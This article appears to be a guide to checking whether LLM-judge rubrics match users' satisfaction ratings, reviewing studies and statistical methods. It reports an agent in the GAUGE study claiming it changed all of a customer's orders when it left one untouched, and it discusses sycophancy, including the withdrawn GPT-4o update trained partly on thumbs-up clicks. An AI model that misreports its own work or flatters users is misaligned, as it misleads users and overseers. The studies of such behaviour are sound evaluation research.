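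Three LLM judges read the full record of each rated session and estimated the user's satisfaction from 1 to 5. The correlation with the users' own star ratings was 0.23 for Claude 4, 0.22 for o3 and 0.14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt asked directly how satisfied the user was, so a badly chosen set of dimensions can't explain these low correlations. The judges' estimates also tended to be lower than the users' ratings, and o3 rarely gave a 5.

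A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reached a correlation of 0.29 with users' ratings. It used 15 features of each session, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had pushed code to the shared repository. It had an advantage over the judges because it had learned from other users' ratings, while the judges had seen none. Even so, its predictions accounted for only about 8% of the variation in ratings.

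Judges did no better with spoken job interviews. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Allbert, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) covers over 5,000 interviews that micro1's AI interviewer held with job candidates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the transcripts for conversational quality, the technical quality of the questions and how accurately the system assessed the candidate. Most of these scores correlated below 0.11 with the star ratings candidates gave. The score for the soft-skills assessment reached 0.53, but only ten interviews had that score.

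The judge scored written transcripts, in which the researchers had corrected the grammar and removed filler words. The transcripts didn't show whether the voice sounded robotic or the replies came slowly, and candidates may have cared about both. The candidates' ratings may also have reflected how well they thought they had done.

Training a judge on users' feedback may help only a little. *A Note on Code Quality Score* (2025) describes an LLM system that reviews programmers' code. Its developers trained a judge on users' past thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, then tested it on 200 reviews, half rated thumbs-up and half thumbs-down. The judge predicted 62% of the ratings correctly, compared with 56% for a Llama 3.1 70B model not trained on the clicks and 50% for guessing. With 200 reviews, the gap between the two models could be due to chance.

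Users' ratings are hard to predict partly because they can depend on things the transcript doesn't show. Suppose two customers get the same short, correct reply saying they can't return their headphones. One gives it five stars for being quick and clear, and the other gives it one star because they dislike the policy. The transcripts are identical, so no judge could predict both ratings. None of these studies tested how well a person could predict the ratings from the same transcripts, so it isn't clear how far a correlation of 0.2 falls short of what is possible.

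### Nubank's failure checks

Nubank's card-delivery agent is the most encouraging case. Gupta and colleagues wrote five separate yes/no checks for specific failures, such as not collecting the address for a replacement card, rather than asking their judges for an overall quality score. Three operations analysts labelled past conversations for each check and gave their reasons, and the majority label counted as correct.

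The team wrote short judge prompts by hand, then improved them with GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser. A stronger model reads the judge's mistakes alongside the analysts' explanations and proposes new wording, and GEPA keeps the prompts that perform best. The table shows how often the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, matched the analysts on conversations set aside for testing.

| Check | Labelled conversations | Always guessing the commoner label | Starter prompt | Optimised prompt |
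|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card reissue | 888 | 51.1% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Address collection | 90 | 77.8% | 68.9% | 88.9% |
| Delivery data | 816 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 73.0% |
| Conciseness | 246 | 51.1% | 74.0% | 76.9% |

The starter prompt for address collection did worse than always giving the same answer. It penalised the agent for not asking for an address when the customer only wanted to track a card, or had already confirmed that the address on file was right. Optimisation lengthened the prompt from about 12 lines to 80. With the new prompt, the judge first establishes whether the customer needs a new physical card and whether it is going to a new address, then checks what the agent asked for.

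These gains are less certain than they look. The team tested on 30% of the labelled conversations. For address collection that was 27 conversations, and the optimised prompt beat always guessing the same answer by three. The paper's very narrow confidence intervals reflect repeated runs on the same conversations and don't account for the small sample. Gupta and colleagues give no accuracy for the fifth check, whether the agent fully resolved the request, which is probably the one customers care about most.

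Different judge models also agreed more after optimisation, evidently because the new prompt left less room for interpretation. On the card-reissue check, Cohen's kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini rose from 0.00 to 0.745, and kappa between GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950. But Nubank's staff set the standard for these judgements, and customers had no part in the labelling.

Using A/B tests of the agent, Gupta and colleagues plotted each version's average failure rate against its transactional net promoter score (tNPS), both measured relative to the first version, V0. The two best versions, V8 and V10, had failure rates 20 to 25 percentage points lower than V0 and tNPS 37 points higher. V6 barely improved on either measure. A version running on GPT-5 failed less often than one on GPT-4.1 on every check except conciseness, and it did better with customers. The higher tNPS doesn't seem to come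 from handing difficult customers to human staff, because the self-service rate rose by 29 points.

V0 was a weak baseline, though. It could only search a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person, while later versions could also track a card and order a replacement. Customers would prefer those more capable versions, and almost any sensible measure would have ranked them above V0. Knowing whether the checks could separate two good versions would be more useful, but the paper gives only a chart with a handful of points and no correlation coefficient. The team also used the judges' scores to drop unpromising versions, so a version that customers liked but that scored poorly might never have had a proper trial.

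When Nubank applied the same method to other agents, the size of the judged improvement was also a poor guide to the size of the customer gain. A debt-management agent's tNPS rose 40 points, while its judged failures fell only 3.5 percentage points. A credit-limit agent's tNPS rose 4.5 points, although its judged failures fell 15 percentage points on one check and 11 on another. Both agents had fewer judged failures and happier customers, but a team couldn't have used one agent's results to forecast the other's.

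### Why versions are easier to rank than conversations

Nubank compared averages for whole versions of an agent, while the low correlations came from attempts to predict individual ratings or purchases. The interview study allows both comparisons with the same data. It covered five versions of the interviewer, each with a different combination of speech recognition, language model and synthetic voice.

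| Version | Conversational quality (judge, out of 10) | Accuracy (judge, out of 10) | Candidates' rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, GPT-4.1, Cartesia | 8.78 | 8.12 | 4.53 |
| Google, GPT-4.1, OpenAI | 8.53 | 7.88 | 4.41 |
| Whisper, Groq2, OpenAI | 8.36 | 8.08 | 4.30 |
| Whisper, GPT-4o, OpenAI | 8.35 | 8.15 | 4.29 |
| Google, GPT-4o, OpenAI | 8.32 | 8.01 | 4.29 |

Across these five averages, conversational quality correlates with candidates' ratings at above 0.99, although the correlation for individual interviews was close to zero. The accuracy score does not track candidates' ratings at either level, and its correlation with them across the five versions is about −0.06.

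The two results for conversational quality are compatible because the version a candidate got had very little effect on their rating. Allbert and colleagues report that it explained 1.1% of the variation in ratings. Even a judge that gave every interview the true average rating of its version would have a correlation with individual ratings of only about 0.10 (the square root of 0.011), which is roughly what the real judge achieved. So a judge with a correlation that low can still rank the versions correctly.

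Averaging makes the small differences visible. Individual ratings in this study had a standard deviation of about one star, ten times the typical difference between versions. The uncertainty in an average of 1,000 ratings is 1/√1000, or about 0.03 stars, so a difference of 0.1 stars shows up clearly. Averaging reduces the judge's random errors in the same way.

The 0.99 correlation is still far too high to rely on. Three of the five versions have nearly identical ratings, so the correlation depends mainly on the other two. The versions also ran at different times, perhaps with different kinds of candidates. The judge's prompt named the language model that conducted the interview, so the judge may have given GPT-4.1 higher scores because of its reputation.

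Two studies from Meta tested more versions, but they used models trained on users' behaviour instead of prompted judges. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a chatbot reply would get a "Love" reaction, which users give to about 0.1% of messages. They ran ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts and averaged the predictions for each version. The averages correlated at 0.95 with the versions' actual rates of Love reactions in A/B tests. None of the ten had been trained to earn Love reactions, so the result may not hold for a version that had.

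*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for predicting how changes to an assistant will affect user engagement. A model estimates from a reply whether the user will come back within six hours. The method averages the model's scores over 4,832 fixed test cases for each version of the assistant, then uses a formula fitted to earlier experiments to convert differences in score into expected changes in engagement. After fixing the formula, the researchers tested its predictions on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments. The full method achieved an F1 score of 81.1%, a measure that is high only if most predicted changes are real and most real changes are predicted. It never predicted a gain where there was a loss or the reverse. Without the formula, the model's scores achieved an F1 of 34.3% and got the direction wrong 31 times.

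Averaging over thousands of cases was not enough in that study, since the uncorrected scores were averages too. The full method worked best when the two versions used models from different capability tiers and less well when the models were similar, as they usually are in week-to-week comparisons. Engagement also differs from satisfaction, because people may come back soon after a conversation that failed to solve their problem.

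Averaging also does not remove systematic errors. If a new prompt makes all the shop agent's answers warmer and the judge overvalues warmth, scoring more conversations will only make the team more confident in a false improvement.

Chen, Malhotra and colleagues found that users rated OpenHands about 7% lower when it ran on GPT-5 than when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4, even though an LLM used to detect failures found fewer with GPT-5. It flagged misunderstandings of the user in 18% of GPT-5 sessions, compared with 28% for Claude, and unfinished work in 35%, compared with 46%.

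The likely reason is that the LLM looked for evidence of failure in the users' messages. People working with GPT-5 sent 14 messages on average, compared with 19 for Claude, and 45% of their sessions ended with code pushed to the repository, compared with 61% for Claude. The researchers think that many GPT-5 users gave up early. When users leave without complaining, their messages contain no complaint for the judge to detect, so a falling failure rate can mean that the agent has improved or that users are giving up. Checking whether users finish their tasks would help a team determine which has happened.

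### Broad scores and narrow checks

Narrow checks may follow users' opinions better than broad ones. Nubank's judges looked for specific failures, while the interview judge scored broad qualities such as how natural the dialogue was. PULSE offers some support, because its random forest did slightly better than an LLM judge with one broad question. An LLM supplied nine of the forest's 15 features, including yes/no answers about seven kinds of failure. But, unlike the broad judges, the forest had also learned from users' ratings, which could explain its advantage.

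Nubank's success could also have several explanations. Its checks were narrow, but the team had also fitted them to hundreds of human labels, used them to compare versions instead of single conversations, and tested versions that differed greatly in what they could do. Narrowness alone wasn't enough, because the address check was just as narrow when its starter prompt did worse than guessing. The matchmaking study also counts against the idea that narrow checks work better, because pacing is a broad quality and was one of the two best predictors of a sale.

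None of these studies scored the same conversations with both a broad rubric and a set of narrow checks, then compared both sets of scores with users' ratings. A team with a few hundred rated conversations could do this by tuning both methods on the same subset of them and testing on the rest.

Either way, narrow checks make problems easier to fix. When one of Nubank's checks flagged a missing address question, the team could find the part of the agent's prompt responsible and change only that. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) uses 24 narrow features of coding sessions because an LLM could label them in every stretch of work it studied. Only 4% of those stretches had a record of whether the code survived, and 6% had a record of whether the project accepted the changes.

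An A/B test doesn't always show whether a judge's scores matter to users. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a service that shows viewers short explanations of why it recommends a title. A judge aligned with human graders vetted the explanations, and the team then compared showing them with showing none in a five-week test on tens of millions of members. Sessions in which a member found something to watch rose by 0.3%, which the team considers worthwhile at its scale. Because the alternative was no explanation, the test didn't establish whether higher-scoring explanations help viewers more than lower-scoring ones.

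## When user satisfaction is a poor measure of quality

Rewriting a judge's rubric until its scores match users' ratings can make the agent worse. Suppose the shop's agent sends Answer C, the warm reply that wrongly gives the customer 60 days to return opened headphones. The customer was hoping for that answer and gives it five stars. A week later the shop refuses the return, but nobody asks the customer to rate the answer again. A rubric fitted to ratings like this one would reward the agent for wrong answers that please customers.

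### Satisfying conversations that failed

*GAUGE*, by three researchers at Amazon, tests a common way of choosing between agents. A language model plays customers who talk to each candidate, a judge scores the transcripts, and the team releases the candidate with the higher score. The researchers produced about 3,700 transcripts by running 25 agent configurations, built on models from six providers, on retail and airline tasks from the τ²-bench benchmark. Software checked whether each task had succeeded, mainly by comparing the final state of the database with the correct one.

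Three people also rated 150 transcripts from 1 to 7, without knowing which agent had taken part or whether it had completed the task. Their combined rating was 5 or higher for 40 conversations, and the agent had failed the task in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was 57.3%, so the agent was no more likely to have succeeded in the highly rated conversations than in the rest. In one of those 23, a customer asked to change the T-shirts in all their pending orders. The agent said it had made the changes but had left one order as it was, and the conversation was rated 5.5.

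With only 40 satisfying conversations, the true failure rate among them could be anywhere from about 42% to 71%. The correlation of −0.15 between satisfaction and success is better evidence because it uses all 150 conversations. Its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.30 to 0.01, so a useful positive relationship is unlikely.

But the panel members were not the customers. They saw only the visible text and were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". A real customer would open the parcel and find the wrong T-shirts, though probably after giving a rating. The 150 transcripts also appear to come from a separate set of 720, which the researchers produced by running one model with 12 settings, four of them deliberately weakened, for example by stopping the agent after a few steps. The study therefore shows that a conversation can feel good and still fail, but not how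 often a team's own customers are happy with failures.

The researchers' "policy-aware" judge received the tool calls and the customer's goal, and its rubric prioritized following policy and resolving the task. In the main set of transcripts, 40.2% of all conversations failed, compared with 20.0% of those this judge accepted. A second judge prompt included only the visible text and asked how the conversation felt, and 32.7% of the conversations accepted with that prompt had failed. The two prompts differed in both evidence and instructions, so it isn't clear which contributed more to the policy-aware judge's better result.

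The judge's 20.0% and the panel's 57.5% are not comparable because they come from different conversations. On the panel's sample, 47.6% of the conversations that the policy-aware judge accepted had failed, only modestly better than 57.3%.

The policy-aware judge also ranked agents well overall, with a correlation of 0.94 between its average scores and the agents' success rates. But on the 87 pairs of agents whose success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, it scored the less successful agent higher 31% of the time (95% confidence interval 12% to 50%), compared with under 1% for pairs further apart. Some of these may not be real errors, since each measured success rate had a standard error of about 3 to 6 points. Averaging four judges left this rate at 31%. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close cut it to 14.8%, but left more than half of these 87 pairs unranked.

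### Flattery and good ratings

Users may also be satisfied because an agent flatters them. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or praise them even when this doesn't serve them. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trained a model update partly on a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal may have caused only part of the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

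Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went with the users' reaction. It later described this as "the wrong call" and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. Even when a randomised test establishes that users prefer one version, it doesn't establish that the version is better for them.

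OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. It still aimed to satisfy users, but it no longer trusted a click made right after a reply to measure their satisfaction.

More recent experiments have tested whether people prefer agreeable answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an "objective" one told to put accuracy before agreement, two sycophantic ones, and the standard model with no added instructions. Each version first answered factual questions while a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the standard model 59.6%, and the more sycophantic version 8.7%.

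Then 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions. They found the objective version less respectful than the standard model and gave it an average satisfaction rating of 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41. The sycophantic versions didn't score significantly higher than the standard model, perhaps because that model was already quite sycophantic. A team that trains its agent to disagree more may therefore see the agent's ratings fall, but adding flattery may not raise them.

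The policy questions were matters of opinion, so participants weren't choosing wrong answers over right ones. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as how often it agreed, so participants may have just disliked its tone. It also isn't clear that the agreeable versions served people worse. When another 198 people revised emails using feedback from one of the versions, an LLM grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

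When people can compare assistants directly, many choose the agreeable one. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, all unlabelled. Of these people, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, and they tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. In another of the team's experiments, people rated a sycophantic assistant well above a neutral one for emotional support but about the same for practical advice and new perspectives.

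Flattery can harm people other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model rated its responses more highly, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again than people who used a non-sycophantic model. They were also less willing to repair the conflict, and the other person in the conflict doesn't get to rate the conversation.

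*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, found that a measurably sycophantic model still improved people's accuracy, on average, on decisions with a correct answer. It also found little evidence that users' choices push models towards more harmful sycophancy, though it doesn't rule out harm in politics or personal conflicts. A question about a returns policy has a correct answer, so flattery is probably a smaller risk for the headphones agent than for one that gives relationship advice.

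### Who gives ratings

Only about 5% of the coding sessions studied by Chen and colleagues had a rating, and the few people who give ratings may not be typical. If a share q of users are satisfied, and dissatisfied users are k times as likely to leave a rating, the share of positive ratings will be:

q / (q + k(1 − q))

Suppose 80% of users are satisfied. If dissatisfied users are five times as likely as satisfied users to leave a rating, only 44% of ratings will be positive. If they are half as likely, 89% will be.

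Researchers have reported that user feedback can both overstate and understate answer quality. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) argue that unhappy users are over-represented in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They cite a deployed system whose feedback suggested that 34% of its answers were good, compared with 83% after correction. The 83% figure comes from their own earlier disclosure, and the new paper tests the correction only on simulated feedback.

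In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) used GPT-4.1 to estimate customer satisfaction, on a scale of 1 to 5, from the transcripts of 8,880 support conversations at a consumer-goods company. Customers had rated only 6% of these conversations. The average estimate was 3.62 for customers who had left a rating and 2.91 for those who hadn't, so the company's survey probably made its service look better than it was.

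The estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the ratings customers gave in the chat window. This is much higher than the correlations for LLM judges of coding sessions or job interviews, perhaps because a support chat records most of what the customer experienced. But nobody could check the estimates for customers who gave no rating. That group also included people who had phoned, while most of the ratings came from chats, so the gap may partly reflect differences between phone and chat. Hong and Potteiger work for the company that supplies the software used in the study.

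A team therefore can't assume its ratings are too low or too high. If the same kinds of people rate every version of an agent, comparisons between versions may still be sound. But if a new version makes frustrated users leave before the rating request appears, its average rating can rise.

### Harm that appears after the rating

A rating can reflect only what the user knows when they give it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied over 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had marked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A classifier flagged conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed personal judgments or decisions to the model. The flagged conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than conversations in general.

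Ratings differed according to whether users had noticed harm. Thumbs-up were more common than average where the transcript suggested that a user had come to believe something false, but much less common where users had acted on the model's advice in ways that didn't reflect their own values. In those latter transcripts, users often expressed regret. One said of a message the model had drafted, "it wasn't me". The classifier makes mistakes, clear cases of harm were rare, and we can't tell from the study how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Still, we would expect this pattern if people mark an answer down only once they realise it has hurt them.

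Some harms may be too gradual to show up in any single rating. Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none, for three weeks. People with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them than people with the neutral one. But they reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7), although they spent no less time with other people. A team that looked only at ratings of the conversations would have missed this difference.

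### Failures that users notice and judges miss

User ratings are still useful because users often notice failures that a judge misses. Hong and Potteiger read 83 chats in which GPT-4.1's estimate was at least two points away from the customer's rating. The estimate was too high in 39, and 23 of these were polite, fluent chats in which the assistant only partly did what the customer wanted. In one, the customer asked where to buy a product, and the assistant kept offering general guidance. GPT-4.1 estimated a rating of 4, but the customer gave 1. Correcting the judge towards these ratings would make it better at recognising failure.

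The estimate was too low in the other 44 chats. In 29 of these, the customer's problem was still unsolved when the chat ended, but many customers gave a top rating. One customer with an incomplete delivery gave a 5 after the assistant took down the details. That is a reasonable rating of the service, but the company can't use it to determine whether the missing item arrived.

Users' ratings of coding agents are also weakly related to results. Chen and colleagues found slightly higher ratings in sessions where the agent pushed code to the shared repository (correlation 0.12), whereas the correlation in *GAUGE* was not positive. *GAUGE* treats satisfaction and task success as complementary and recommends checking both.

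Letting a team overrule its users is also risky, and the team needs a better reason than its own taste. Someone presumably put "structure" in the headphones rubric because they believed it was good for customers. If the team can dismiss low ratings by saying that customers don't know what is good for them, it can defend any dimension it likes.

### Which dimensions to keep

For each dimension, a team can ask whether users value it and whether it protects them or anyone else. A dimension should go only if the answer to both questions is no. For the shop's agent, the answers might be:

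| Dimension | Do users value it? | Does it protect anyone? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | Yes | Not usually | Keep, and use ratings to set its weight |
| Accuracy | Yes, when they can check it | Yes, the customer | Keep, whatever the ratings show |
| Checking identity before discussing an order | Often not | Yes, the account holder | Keep, whatever the ratings show |
| An opening and closing in every reply | No | No | Remove |

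Ratings alone can't answer the second question. Accuracy may not correlate with satisfaction because customers can't tell which answers are wrong. *Feedback by Design* (2026) lists difficulty verifying answers as one of four barriers to useful feedback on chatbots. The correlation will also be close to zero if nearly every answer is accurate, because accuracy then barely varies. Privacy checks may even lower satisfaction, because honest customers have to answer extra questions to keep strangers out of their accounts.

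The team should keep a dimension that users don't value only if it can name the harm the dimension prevents, who would suffer it, and what evidence apart from ratings would reveal it. For accuracy, the harm is a customer posting back headphones that the shop won't accept, and the evidence is the number of refused returns that followed the agent's advice. For privacy, the harm is a stranger learning someone's address, and a test with fake callers would reveal it. A two-sentence reply without a closing is unlikely to cause comparable harm. Safety and accuracy also need a minimum score.

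Some qualities, such as agreement, can please users and harm them at the same time. A warmth dimension can reward agreement by accident. The shop could define warmth by how the agent delivers bad news, so that "No, I'm afraid not" can get full marks and a false promise of 60 days gets no extra credit for pleasing the user.

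## How to find the dimensions that are out of line with users

The shop's team suspects that its rubric overrates structure and leaves out directness, but its only evidence is one unhappy customer and its own opinion. It can look for more evidence by comparing the judge's scores with customers' ratings in its conversation logs. This takes less work than running experiments and suggests which qualities to test. Experiments that change those qualities in the answers can then show which one caused a score or a rating to change.

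### Checking the judge first

It makes sense to test the judge before blaming the rubric, because scores that vary at random won't track anything. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google recommended in October 2026. First, the team has the judge score the same output several times, and large swings suggest that the rubric is ambiguous. Next, it compares the judge with human experts using a chance-corrected measure, because a lenient judge can seem accurate when most of the test answers are good. Finally, it gives each criterion to a separate evaluator and runs at least two different models on the same output to see where they disagree.

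The advice to correct for chance has good support. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including models from April 2026, across about 541,000 judgments. They found that plain agreement rates systematically overstate how well judges tell answers apart.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence because judges share many errors. *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose outputs are highly correlated. A few dissenting judges can be more informative than the majority. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore, 14 models checked feedback on buggy Python programs. Majority voting had a worst-case error of 14.8%. Rejecting any output that at least four judges called invalid cut this to 2.8%.

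A judge could pass Google's whole audit and still prefer Answer B to Answer A, because no part of the audit involves customers.

### Matching scores with users' ratings

The team needs a table with one row per conversation. Each row should hold the judge's score on every dimension, the customer's rating or a later outcome, the answer's length, the type of question, the agent version and an anonymous customer number. The rating and the scores must cover the same part of the conversation. For example, Chen and colleagues averaged the star ratings when an OpenHands session had several. That average would be a poor match for scores from a judge that had read only the final answer.

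Faulty data can make a dimension look useless. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) describes a staged procedure for choosing a judge, which the team tried on an AI coach for dental hygiene students. An early stage checks for missing scores, scores outside the scale, duplicated columns and metrics on which every answer got the same score.

The team should also check how much the customers who left ratings differ from those who didn't. With OpenHands, the two groups' sessions differed mainly in the number of messages, but users who left no rating might still have rated similar sessions differently. The team can check this more directly by choosing a few hundred unrated conversations at random and asking those customers for a rating, perhaps in return for a small voucher. Some still won't answer, so the team should also use an outcome it can observe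 for everyone, such as whether the customer contacted the shop again about the same problem.

Software can estimate the missing ratings. *BoRP* (2026) predicts satisfaction from the numbers a language model computes as it reads a conversation, using a small add-on trained on 700 expert annotations. One GPU can process about 1.4 million sessions a day, at roughly $4 per 100,000 sessions. These estimates could show whether conversations look worse among customers who left no rating, but they reflect the experts' idea of satisfaction, so the team would still need to ask some customers.

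### Testing each dimension alone and then together

The simplest test is the correlation between each dimension's score and the user's rating. It can mislead when a third factor affects both, which is called confounding. Suppose customers who ask to track a parcel get short replies and give high ratings, while those who are refused a return get long, complete explanations and give low ratings. Completeness will then seem to lower ratings even if it makes no difference within either group. The matchmaking pilot had a similar problem, because it mixed human and AI sellers and only the humans had made sales.

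Regression can separate these influences:

rating = a + Σ bₖsₖ + c·log(length) + question type + agent version + error

Here sₖ is the score on dimension k, and bₖ is the expected change in the rating when that score rises by one point and the rest of the formula stays the same. Each question type and each agent version adds its own fixed amount to the expected rating. If some customers rated several conversations, the margins of error should be computed with each customer's ratings treated as a group.

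If completeness annoys customers because it makes answers longer, controlling for length will hide that harm, so the team should run the regression with and without length as a control. It should not control for anything that happens after the answer, such as the customer's tone in later messages. Chen and colleagues read 20 low-rated coding sessions and found that angry or numerous messages often followed concrete failures, such as missing software or failed tests, so controlling for those messages would hide part of the damage the failures did.

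A dimension can look useful alone and harmful in the regression. With two standardised dimensions, the weight on the first is:

β₁ = (r₁ − r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

where r₁ and r₂ are the dimensions' correlations with the rating and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. Suppose structure has a correlation of 0.2 with ratings, completeness has 0.4, and the two have a correlation of 0.7 with each other. The weight on structure is (0.2 − 0.28) / 0.51, or about −0.16. Structure seemed helpful only because well-structured answers also tended to be complete. Among equally complete answers, the more structured ones got slightly lower ratings.

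This overlap also makes the weights less certain. At a correlation of 0.7, the team needs about twice as many conversations to estimate either weight as precisely as if the two dimensions were uncorrelated. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) proposes checking whether a rubric's dimensions measure separate things. If structure and completeness almost always get the same score, a regression can't show which one customers care about.

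Negative weights need cautious reading for the same reason. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, scored about 5,000 pairs of long answers on nine dimensions and used regression to predict which answer people preferred. Coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights, conciseness had a moderate positive weight, and relevance and grammar had negative weights. It is very unlikely that people wanted irrelevant answers. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance and grammar scores may barely have differed between the paired answers, and overlap with the other dimensions could be another cause. Most of the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange, so they reflect the opinions of general readers more than those of the person who asked.

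The separate dimensions can be informative even when an overall score isn't. In *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a model's direct answer about user satisfaction correlated at only about 0.2 with human judges' ratings, even after calibration to each judge. A formula fitted to the model's answers to eight narrower questions predicted the ratings with about half the error of always guessing the average. A low correlation for the composite score is therefore a reason to examine the dimensions, because the whole rubric may not need replacing.

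### Correcting for many tests

When no relationship exists, a test at the usual 5% level still has a one-in-20 chance of finding one. With 13 independent tests, the chance of at least one such false finding is 1 − 0.95¹³, or 49%. To correct for this with Holm's method, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It compares the first with 0.05/13, the second with 0.05/12, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

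The comparison of OpenHands running on GPT-5 and on Claude Sonnet 4 shows how much this can matter. Chen and colleagues tested 13 features and found four p-values below 0.05:

| Feature | p-value | Holm threshold | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code pushed to the repository | 0.003 | 0.0038 | Yes |
| Number of user messages | 0.028 | 0.0042 | No |
| Unfinished work | 0.036 | 0.0045 | No |
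| Misunderstood the user | 0.039 | 0.0050 | No |

The finding that GPT-5 users pushed code less often remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the lower rates of misunderstanding and unfinished work with GPT-5 could be due to chance. Similarly, one of Soumik's strategies for reducing judge bias raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 points (p = 0.004), but this result was not significant after correction.

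### How many conversations a team needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of ρ at the 5% level, the team needs about this many conversations:

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / atanh(ρ))² + 3

Atanh, the inverse hyperbolic tangent, converts a correlation to a scale on which its standard error is about 1/√(n − 3). The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. When four dimensions are tested with a cautious threshold of 0.05/4, 2.50 replaces 1.96.

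| True correlation | Conversations needed, one dimension | Conversations needed, four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 62 | 87 |
| 0.2 | 194 | 275 |
| 0.1 | 782 | about 1,110 |

Spearman correlations require roughly 6% more ratings. If 5% of users leave ratings, as with OpenHands, collecting 194 ratings takes about 3,900 sessions. At the 0.6% rate in Google's coding assistant, it takes over 32,000 answers.

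A small sample also can't show that a dimension is useless. The matchmaking study by Chen and colleagues had 60 conversations, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.2 only about a third of the time. Its correlation between contextual memory and purchases was 0.018, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.24 to 0.27. Before dropping a dimension, a team should check that the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter.

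### Reading the worst disagreements

Regression can test only the dimensions that the rubric already has. Someone has to read the conversations to discover that directness, for example, is missing. The team can convert the judge's composite scores and the customers' ratings to percentile ranks, then find the conversations where the two ranks differ most. It can read perhaps 40 that the judge ranked much higher than the customer did and 40 that the judge ranked much lower. For each one, the reader writes a sentence naming the quality that explains the gap, such as "the answer comes in the third paragraph".

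The reader should also see 40 conversations where the judge and customer agreed, mixed in without labels. If the answer comes late in 25 of the 40 conversations that the judge overrated and in 24 of the 40 where the two agreed, lateness doesn't explain the disagreement.

*Build an expert judge*, from Google's Chrome for Developers, similarly suggests having experts label 30 to 50 samples as pass or fail and write down their reasons, which developers use to find out why the judge differs. That is enough to find a common fault, but even with 50 samples, a team could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.39 or stronger. The course also suggests having an LLM draft the labels and reasons for experts to correct. This saves time, but experts may accept a plausible reason that they wouldn't have thought of themselves, so it seems a poor idea when the aim is to discover what the rubric omits.

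Some disagreements have causes other than the rubric. The customer may dislike the returns policy, or may not have noticed that the answer was wrong. The judge may also have misapplied a sound criterion. The team can check for this by having people score the same answers with the rubric.

Language models can suggest qualities missing from a rubric, but they overlook some. Chen and colleagues showed five models example coding sessions and asked for features that would predict satisfaction. The best two found 12 of the 15 features the researchers had developed with experts. The models did well on features about users' messages and the agent's mistakes but found at most three of the five about task progress, and two models found none of those. Yet whether the agent had pushed code was one of the two most useful predictors of ratings. A team that asks a model for ideas should therefore add its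 own signs that the customer's task succeeded.

When the team finds a quality by reading conversations, it needs to test that quality on conversations that nobody has read yet. Testing it on the same conversations would mostly confirm the pattern that suggested it.

### Learning criteria from conversation logs

Reading a few dozen conversations can miss less common complaints. Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, introduced a method called SPUR that extracts criteria from hundreds of rated conversations:

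1. GPT-4 reads each conversation with its thumbs-up or thumbs-down and lists up to three reasons for the user's satisfaction or dissatisfaction.
2. It condenses the reasons, batch by batch, into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction.
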